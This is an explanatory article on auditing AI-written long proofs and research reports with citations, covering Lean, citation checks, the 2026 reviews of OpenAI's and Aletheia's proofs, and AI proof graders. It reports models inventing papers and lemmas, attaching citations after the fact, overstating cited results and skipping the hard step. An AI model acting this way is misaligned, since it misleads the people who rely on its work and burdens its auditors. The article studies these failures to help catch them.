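# AI-assisted auditing of long proofs and of answers that cite documents

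## What it means to audit an AI's reasoning, and why long proofs and citations are harder

Auditing an AI's reasoning means checking whether the steps and sources it gives for a conclusion support that conclusion. This differs from checking whether the conclusion is true, because a true conclusion can rest on a flawed argument. Auditing is now hard because AI systems write mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read in full, and because research agents write reports with more citations than most readers will open. These agents, often sold as "deep research", search many sources over many steps before writing a report.

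The checker is the person, language model or ordinary program that passes or rejects a step or a citation. Most of the methods in use combine these kinds of checker.

### A ten-line argument

Here is about the easiest case an auditor could get, a proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd.

1. Let a and b be odd whole numbers.
2. A number is odd when it is one more than twice a whole number.
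3. So a = 2j + 1 for some whole number j.
4. Likewise b = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
5. So ab = (2j + 1)(2k + 1).
6. Multiplying out, ab = 4jk + 2j + 2k + 1.
7. So ab = 2(2jk + j + k) + 1.
8. 2jk + j + k is a whole number, because j and k are.
9. So ab is one more than twice a whole number.
10. So ab is odd.

Every premise and step is on the page, so anyone with school algebra can check the proof in a couple of minutes without opening another document. If line 4 reused the letter j, so that b = 2j + 1, the algebra would still be correct and the conclusion would still be true. But an auditor should reject the argument, because it would cover only the case where a and b are equal.

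Researchers first tried AI help on short, self-contained material. Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 studied critiques that models wrote of summaries and code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that these critiques helped people find flaws, though they sometimes included invented problems. In their own tests on code and logic puzzles, a single independent critique gave a weaker AI judge most of the benefit of a full debate. The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique instead of trusting it.

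Step-by-step error labels were another early aid. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supplies them for answers that leading models gave to recent olympiad questions, so researchers can test whether a checker can locate the faulty step in a proof as well as recognize that the proof is faulty. The set holds 200 proofs on 80 problems, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026).

### What length changes

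Suppose each step of a proof is sound with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A proof of n steps is then free of error with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.99 for 10 steps and about 0.61 for 500. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument back to David Hume and note that past seven hundred steps, such a proof is more likely than not to have failed. For a 500-step proof to be free of error with probability 0.99, the error rate would have to fall to about one step in 50,000.

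The checker makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it will usually raise no false alarms in a 10-step argument but about five in a 500-step one. Those 500 steps contain half a real error on average, so even a checker that catches every error raises about ten false alarms for each real error. If one flag is enough to reject a proof, the checker will reject more than 99% of sound 500-step proofs.

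Real proofs don't behave quite like this, because their steps are not independent. Many steps can rely on the same lemma, or intermediate result. An error in that lemma can invalidate forty later steps, so checking it carefully protects all forty. Errors therefore tend to cluster. *Hard2Verify* labels any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, so a count of wrong steps overstates the number of separate mistakes, and the rate of wrong steps is not a suitable input for the formula above.

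Some proofs also reach the same claim by more than one route. Viteri and DeDeo calculate how often a claim would lose its support if it rested on two independent lines of reasoning and both had to fail. With 250 steps in each line and the same error rate, both fail about 5% of the time, compared with 39% for a single chain of 500 steps.

The 0.61 figure is the chance of no error of any kind, including slips that an author can repair without changing the result. If only one error in ten were substantial, meaning that it invalidates the result, the chance of no substantial error would be about 0.95.

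Viteri and DeDeo modelled how belief spreads through the networks of claims in 48 machine-aided proofs and four human texts, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even with a step error rate of 1%, the modelled belief in the final theorem was above 0.9 in every case they list. But their model describes how people become convinced of false claims as well as true ones, so a tightly connected proof can feel certain even when it contains a fatal mistake.

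Errors are also not spread evenly across the steps. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes proofs for open research problems. While building it, the team found that language models tend to spell out the routine steps at length and write "clearly" in place of an argument at the hard step. On two probability problems, when the team dropped its rule that the system must mark and fully explain the key steps, the system worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. A reader who checks random pages of such a proof will mostly see good mathematics and may miss the gap.

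### What a citation changes

In the ten-line proof the evidence was all in the text. A citation puts it somewhere else. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the real cost of checking a research agent's report lies in tracing, that is, in working out which passage is supposed to support which sentence. Once the auditor has found the passage, there are several separate things to ask:

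- Does the source exist?
- Does it say what the citing sentence claims?
- Is it reliable, and still current?
- Did it shape the answer, or did the system attach it afterwards?
- What did the answer leave out?

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the source exists. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model without internet access that based a proof about knots on "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent 2013 journal article, for which it gave authors and page numbers. When the team, at Google DeepMind, trained its mathematics agent Aletheia to use search, invented papers became much rarer, but subtler errors replaced them. In one proof, the agent cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain.

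In that second failure, a citation does not support the claim attached to it, and people often make this mistake too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations in medical writing. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations misrepresent the source in some way and 8.0% do so seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. Research agents seem to do worse. Rasheed and colleagues report one evaluation in which the agents' citation accuracy was between 40% and 80%.

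A source can exist and say exactly what the citation claims, yet be unreliable because its journal has retracted it. An auditor who only compares the sentence with the source will miss this. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether the paper had been retracted and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research did not do this for any paper. The tests date from mid-2025, and newer models may well do better.

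A cited source can support an answer without having shaped it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of Germany. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a model answer from passages that a search has just fetched. But the model may have learned in training that the capital is Berlin, write that down, and then look for a passage to cite. It may pick one that states the fact, so nothing looks wrong, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

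Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using small open models and a stricter control. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the base model's citations switched to the text with the planted words, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

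If an auditor only wants to know whether a claim has support, a citation that the model added after writing the claim can be enough. Such citations become misleading when the auditor checks a few, finds them sound, and infers that the rest of the answer also came from the documents.

Omissions are the hardest errors to check because there is nothing on the page to look up. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in a novel lay in a coma. The model cited sources for the book's title and for its being a novel, but none for its answer, "three months". An answer can also leave out contrary evidence. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a similarity search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm or refute the claim, and the agent then chooses what to report. There is little data on human authors to compare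 with, as Baethge and Jergas found no study that measured missing citations.

### Theorems as citations, and Lean

Long proofs, like cited reports, depend on other documents. A research proof routinely uses theorems from other papers, and each use is a citation. An auditor must ask the questions above about it and also check that the theorem's hypotheses hold in the new setting. For example, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must pass through zero. The function 1/x is −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, yet it is never zero. A proof that applied the theorem to 1/x could quote it word for word from a reliable textbook, but the step would still fail because 1/x is not continuous at 0.

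The QED system runs five checks on every theorem that a proof cites. The link must work, the title and authors must match, the statement must appear at the place given, the wording must be the same, and the proof must meet all the theorem's conditions. Only the last check requires mathematics, and the others are clerical. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has an AI checker sort what each step depends on into three lists: statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and background too basic to need a source.

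Lean does this sorting and checking mechanically. It is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs as code, and Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. At its centre is the kernel, about 8,000 lines of code that accept or refuse each logical step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, stress that nothing else needs to be trustworthy. An AI model may search for a proof as erratically as it likes, because the result counts only if the kernel accepts it. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that in March 2026 held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions. Two lines from the notes give the flavour:

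```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines "odd" just as line 2 of the ten-line proof did. The second proves that 3 is odd by setting k = 1 and having Lean check that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. With k = 2, Lean would reject the proof.

A Lean proof that uses a Mathlib theorem must prove each of the theorem's hypotheses, so Lean would reject the misuse of 1/x. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) argues that full formal derivations would make theorems more credible if people could carry them out, and that length is the only obstacle. Length matters less with Lean, because its kernel can check derivations too long for any person to work through.

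Lean cannot check whether a statement matches what its author meant. If the definition above were mistyped as `2 * k + 2`, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is odd.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and cost

Where no kernel is available, an auditor needs to know how often a checker errs in each direction. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the checker rejects or flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it rejects or flags. Researchers use other names, not always consistently. Sun uses "false positive" for a sound proof that the checker rejects, while An and colleagues use it for a faulty proof that the checker accepts.

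Sun's experiment illustrates the two rates. It used 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, of which human experts judged 11 sound and 10 faulty, and averaged the results over three runs. The checker was credited with catching a faulty proof only if it also located a faulty step.

| Checker | Faulty proofs caught (of 10) | Catch rate | Sound proofs rejected (of 11) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
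| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 7.67 | 77% | 2.67 | 24% |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 8 | 80% | 3.67 | 33% |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 90% | 2 | 18% |
| Sun's step-by-step agent | 10 | 100% | 3 | 27% |

The last two checkers each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so their accuracy is equal. The agent caught the one faulty proof that the other checker missed, but it also raised one more false alarm. Its false alarms came largely from conventions that specialists leave unstated. With so few proofs, one verdict changes a rate by nine or ten percentage points, so the gaps in the table are suggestive at best.

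It also matters whether a checker rejects a flawed proof for the right reason. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a larger test of AI checkers, the average catch rate fell by 12.3 points when a rejection counted only if the checker correctly explained the error.

For a method to be practical, checking an answer must take far fewer resources than producing it. Each of the five research projects QED solved cost between about $50 and $1,000. Expert attention was scarcer than money. To avoid overburdening the experts, An and colleagues asked them to judge at most one proof per problem, except in probability. The ideal is what Freer and Subramanian call a certificate, something hard to find and easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

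Most AI output comes with no certificate, but an imperfect checker can still pass the test. Suppose a checker for the 500-step proof catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Under the independence assumption, it flags five or six steps for an expert to review. If the expert judges each of them correctly, the chance that an error remains drops from 39% to about 10%. At ten minutes a step, the review takes about an hour, while reading the whole proof would take more than eighty.

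## Human review of OpenAI's AI-generated proofs in 2026

Mathematicians reviewed three batches of proofs from OpenAI's internal models in 2026. In February the company posted attempts at ten problems that outside mathematicians had chosen. It posted ten research results in August and 722 manuscripts in October. Lean had checked the main results in the August batch but fewer than half of those in the October batch, so reviewers had much more help with the August proofs.

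### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians set up the First Proof challenge to see how well AI systems answer research questions without an expert's help. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, each with an unpublished proof of about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They posted the questions on February 5 and the answers on February 13.

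Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues later explained in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that the organizers did not grade the attempts. The scores for the two big companies therefore come from the companies themselves, which asked experts to judge their systems' proofs.

Google DeepMind entered its agent Aletheia, which solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) by majority verdict of the experts, according to Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. Some of those experts had ties to Google. The agent gave no answer on the other four problems, because the team had designed it not to answer when it could not find a proof it rated as reliable. The team suspects that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for more reliable ones, because expert checking time is scarce.

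The score of six is a best-of-two result. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, and a person chose which proof to count for each problem. The two versions produced twelve proofs that passed the agent's own checks, and the experts rejected three of them.

The experts were unanimous on every problem except the eighth, where five of seven called the chosen proof correct. None of the seven reported an error in it. Whether a reader calls a proof correct depends partly on how much detail they expect, and the experts disagreed about whether a sketchy passage about smoothing a surface along its edges needed more than the minor revisions a journal would normally ask for.

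OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives at least five of the attempts (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) a high chance of being correct. The company at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff helped their model more than Google's staff helped theirs. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts.

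AI systems solved eight of the ten problems, counting both companies' claims. The mathematician Daniel Litt gives the same rough total in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, but adds that the models "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Litt complains that the models will cite a result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

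### How the failed proofs failed

OpenAI did not say in its post where its proof of problem 2 failed. But the organizers had tried the questions on two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author commented on the results.

Problem 2 asks for a single function that works for every member of a large class of objects. Some attempts built a different function for each object, which is an easier problem with a well-known solution. The best attempt, by ChatGPT, found a suitable function and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. To show this, it relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Paul Nelson, who set the problem, points out that the condition claimed in this result never holds. The rest of the proof depended on this step, and a reader who accepted the word "standard" without checking would have missed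 the error.

Several attempts at problem 7 applied a theorem about shapes built from finitely many pieces to shapes with infinitely many, where it can fail. The Euler characteristic of a finite shape is the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, and so on. If a symmetry swaps the pieces in pairs and leaves no point where it was, gluing each pair together gives a shape with half the Euler characteristic, so the original number must be even. Shmuel Weinberger, the problem's author, describes an infinite shape whose Euler characteristic is 1 both before and after the gluing, although the rule would require the first number to be twice the second. One version of Aletheia made the same mistake.

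Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the authors' comments into four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example from First Proof | Invented or misused theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Problem 5: several runs cited lemmas that do not exist, and one made up a whole paper | Invented |
| Smuggled premise | Problem 1: the model assumed, wrongly, that two probability measures were equivalent | Sometimes a real theorem, used where its conditions fail |
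| Silent change of problem | Problem 3: the model solved a similar problem that already had a published answer | No |
| Local steps that do not fit together | Problem 8: the model smoothed a surface near each corner without showing that the pieces were compatible | No |

They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, write eight proofs for problems 1, 2 and 5. All eight failed. The proofs contained 22 citations. An automatic search matched 16 to real papers and left six for a person to check. None was confirmed as fabricated, although the matching was lenient and accepted one entry that gave an author the wrong initials. The researchers also read the proofs themselves and found a smuggled premise in every one.

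They also tried to automate that reading, and caught half of the faulty proofs. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and an AI judge then decided whether each claim it found mattered to the proof and lacked support. The judge confirmed five claims in four of the proofs, and all five were real faults. The other four faulty proofs contained none of the phrases. In three of them, the model had used a real result in a setting where it does not apply, and in the fourth it had done the same with a formula.

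The set contained no sound proofs, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers also chose the three problems because the authors' comments pointed to fabricated citations and smuggled premises in those proofs, so the counts do not show how common each failure is in general. They do show why checking that references exist would not have fixed these proofs.

First Proof became a formal test in June, when about 30 experts graded 39 proofs from four newer AI systems. For seven of the ten new problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. The referees often complained that proofs gave routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps too little, as the QED team had also noticed. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. On one geometry problem, several proofs copied phrases, notation and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without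 citing it, although the systems built by academic teams had tried to check their citations.

### The ten results of August

On August 1 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that its system generated the arguments and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

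Since Lean's kernel accepted a proof of every main result, the reviewers' doubts concern the written proofs and how well they match the formal ones. The later section on formal statements discusses that match. Lean did reduce the work of comparing the two, because a reader has to study twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. At the time of release, the repository described the statements as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not begun.

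In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) later examined what human reviewers had established. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki had organized the review project and contributed to it, and they say that they are not independent of the record they assess. They also used generative AI in writing and checking their article. They audited the reviews and do not claim to have reconstructed the ten proofs.

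The record held 23 documents on August 27. Eighteen dealt with particular chapters of OpenAI's manuscript, which has one chapter per topic, and the other five covered review methods and ethics. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one report each. Some reviewers worked through constants and lemmas while others looked mainly at the argument's structure or exposition, so the eighteen reports do not amount to eighteen independent checks.

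The audit sorts what reviewers can find into four outcomes:

- **Confirmed error:** someone has established a false statement, an invalid step, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample.
- **Unresolved gap:** the proof does not justify a necessary step well enough for someone else to verify it.
- **Expository omission:** a derivation is missing or compressed, but a reader can supply it without changing the claim. In Chapter 10, for example, the manuscript calls an optimization "direct" when it should show the steps.
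- **Verification incomplete:** the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

Reporting only "no errors found" would hide the difference between an unresolved gap, which is a fault in the proof, and incomplete verification, which is a limit of the review. The Sienickis report no surviving confirmed error in any main result, but this doesn't mean that reviewers have checked every line.

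### The missing overbar in Chapter 6

Reviewers once reported what looked like a serious error in Chapter 6. The chapter is about games in which cooperating players who share quantum entanglement play many rounds at once, and how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows. In the manuscript, W means winning a round and W with a bar over it means losing one. One lemma requires that, given that the players have won every round in a set D, their average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds is greater than some number δ.

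An early audit reported that this lemma's condition was reversed. The auditor had worked from text that software had extracted from the PDF. The software had dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about the chance of *winning* a remaining round.

The two versions can give opposite answers. If the players have a 10% chance of losing each remaining round and δ is 20%, the manuscript's condition fails, because 10% is less than 20%. The damaged version's condition holds, because the chance of winning is 90%.

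The bar also matters to the lemma's logic. The lemma adds rounds to D greedily, one at a time. If the average chance of losing a remaining round is greater than δ, then at least one of those rounds has a chance of loss greater than δ. Adding that round to D multiplies the chance of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ. With δ at 20%, repeating the step brings the chance below 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512. Without the bar, the argument shows only that each step multiplies the chance by more than δ, which gives no useful upper bound.

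The auditor's formula was different from OpenAI's. The objection was reasonable for the auditor's formula, which might even have had a counterexample. After someone looked at the typeset page, the auditors withdrew the objection, and the revised audit records no confirmed error in the chapter. The Sienickis, who had contributed to this audit, want the withdrawn objection and the reason for its withdrawal to stay on the public record, so that readers can see why the verdict changed.

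The episode was a false alarm, and better mathematics or a second reader of the same extracted text would not reliably have prevented it. The existence of a Lean proof was a reason to doubt the objection, but it could not settle the matter, since a written proof can contain a mistake that the formal version avoids. A simple remedy is for the auditor to check the original page before reporting an objection that depends on a sign, a bar, an index or a hypothesis. An AI checker that reads extracted text runs the same risk, possibly on hundreds of papers at a time.

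### Chapter 8 and the later work

The most serious remaining reservation concerns Chapter 8, which proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Neither reviewer found an error. One recommended minor revisions, but the other asked for major ones because several analytic passages, including uniform estimates and a limiting argument, were too compressed to verify independently.

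The Sienickis classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", with possible gaps in the presentation. They refuse to average the two recommendations, which seems right. When a reviewer says that a particular step needs more justification, the next reader knows where to start, and an average would lose that information.

Other mathematicians soon began to use the August results, and the audit describes several kinds of corroboration. Chapter 3 constructs a non-sofic group, meaning an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to find different examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and derived more. Reusing an argument this way requires understanding how it works, so it has a good chance of exposing an error in the main idea, but it doesn't require checking every sentence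 of the original.

A separate counterexample supports part of the result in Chapter 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture implies that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. OpenAI's system disproved it with an infinite family of different groups that all give the same algebra. Working independently at around the same time, a mathematician named Zhou found a pair of such groups. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so only the stronger claim about an infinite family still depends on OpenAI's proof alone.

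Chapter 7 has the most direct support, from a stronger theorem. The chapter is about finding the point of an n-dimensional grid closest to a given target. OpenAI's result is that even finding a grid point whose distance from the target is at most n^(1/400) times the smallest possible is hard. A later paper by Song raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). For n equal to one million, the two factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. Any method that guaranteed the smaller factor would also guarantee the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions.

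The follow-up to Chapter 8 gives much less support because it determines when the volume exactly equals the limit but does not verify the proof that the limit holds. Both that paper and Zhou's disclose help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They are independent of the August project, but a reader who worries that related models make related mistakes should give them somewhat less weight.

Experts told Scientific American (2026) that two of the ten results used earlier ideas without citing them, an omission that Lean does not check for.

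### One sign error, three papers

The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the share unverified at release at about half.

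OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and fixing one obsolete citation. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

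A made-up example shows how one wrong sign can do this. Suppose a quantity equals 5 − 7, but manuscript A adds the numbers and concludes that the quantity is positive. Manuscript B takes the quantity's logarithm, which makes sense only for positive numbers, and manuscript C uses the quantity as a length. Every new step in B and C may be correct. A reader of B who looks up the citation will find that A contains the result B cites. The reader will find the error only by checking A's proof.

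Shared lemmas also make it more likely that many proofs fail together. If ten otherwise sound manuscripts all rely on one lemma with a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail. If each manuscript instead had its own independent 5% risk, that chance would be about one in ten trillion. The expected number of failures is half a manuscript in both cases.

An auditor who knows which papers depend on which can start with the results that the most other results use, and formalize those in Lean first if possible. OpenAI's clarifications of dependencies can therefore help auditors decide what to check first.

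Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%, were withdrawn or revised. That figure covers only problems found almost at once, before most experts had read anything, so it is not an error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that there were probably more errors to find. OSVerify, an AI checker covered in a later section, has since found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Infobae also relays a report that manuscripts other than the three withdrawn ones needed corrections for faults that had invalidated their conclusions.

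### Who should do the checking

In September, the month before the release, the mathematician Henry Cohn had argued on Terence Tao's blog that unverified AI output shifts work onto the community. First Proof gives a rough idea of how much work. In June, about 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 proofs of at most twelve pages each, which comes to about one and a half expert-days per proof. At that rate, grading half of the October manuscripts would take about 550 expert-days, more than two years of full-time work for one person. For an average result, the model had used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

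Deciding what to read took effort. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found OpenAI's list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in or near number theory. Seven seemed relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

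The writing made the proofs harder to review. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The mathematician Melissa Lee said a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem and could not follow it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is weak evidence against the result, since an AI judge that does not check a proof may rate a claim implausible just because it is surprising.

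There is still a good case for releasing the manuscripts. OpenAI calls them raw research data and says that publication will speed up mathematics. It has promised to correct or withdraw faulty papers and to fund workshops on the results. Keeping the manuscripts private would also have had drawbacks. In September the company said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them, and mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claim. Other people extended the August proofs within weeks of their release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

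The August results, however, had Lean proofs from the start, so people could build on them with much less risk. Townsend suggested announcing the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That seems the better policy, since it would have kept most of the benefit of early release and spared readers much of the sorting. OpenAI could still have published the rest later, with clear labels.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. If the list included proofs that the company had rejected, auditors could use it to estimate how often the model produces a convincing but wrong argument, and decide how suspicious to be of the remaining proofs.

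First Proof's organizers have since changed their scoring to account for the reader's time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round, released on October 14, an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one earns, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. Under these rules, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team, passed nine.

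## AI models as graders of written proofs

Expert referees are scarce, so the obvious alternative is to give an AI model a whole proof and ask whether it is correct. Two studies from 2026 tested how far these judgments can be trusted on olympiad proofs, which experts can grade fairly reliably.

### Agreement with expert graders

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The team wrote the solutions by planting errors in correct proofs, which should lower the score by a chosen number of the seven points. About a third of the planted errors were logical gaps, and nearly a quarter were misapplied theorems. Two experts then graded the solutions independently.

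The study measures agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions to which one grader gives i points and the other gives j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the weights are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

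Ordinary correlation doesn't detect when a grader is always too generous. On a second set of solutions, generated by an AI model, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.53 with the target grades but a kappa of only 0.12. It ranked the solutions in roughly the right order but gave them about 3.4 points too many on average.

Ospanov and colleagues treat 0.70, a guideline from automated scoring in education, as the lowest acceptable value. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point 85% of the time. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows results for six models, with 16 grades averaged for each solution. A positive error means the model gave too many points.

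| Model | Kappa with reference and marking scheme | Average error (points) | Kappa without them | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | +2.92 | 0.28 | +1.04 |

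With the marking scheme, most models gave too many points. This is the more dangerous error for an auditor because it lets flawed proofs through. Without the scheme, several of the same models became too harsh, and the best kappa fell to 0.53.

The last three models in the table agreed more closely with the experts when they had less information. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a small model awards most of the points on each line of the marking scheme, whether or not the proof has earned them.

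The team also built a grader that makes a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then scores these arguments over several rounds, concentrating on grades whose arguments have scored well or that it has rarely examined. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary grades, this raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The grader also needs a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a new theorem.

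With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.69 and 0.70 is not meaningful, and even the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 is uncertain. The planted errors also appear in proofs that otherwise follow the reference solution, while proofs written by AI systems may contain errors that are less isolated.

### Smaller models and tailored prompts

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to research auditing. They gave the judge a problem and an AI-written proof, with no reference solution or marking scheme, and asked it to label the proof correct or incorrect. They compared two of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models on three collections of olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. In two of the collections, a proof counted as correct only if it had earned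 all seven points.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs that a judge rejects (its catch rate) and the share of sound proofs that it passes. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small gap given the difference in size between the models. Most of the gap came from smaller models accepting flawed proofs. Their catch rates were 13.3 points lower on average, while their false-alarm rates differed from the larger models' by only 1.1 points.

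The smaller models were also less consistent. The team had each judge grade each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The smaller models trailed by up to about 25 percentage points, so an auditor who ran one of them twice on the same proof could easily get two different verdicts.

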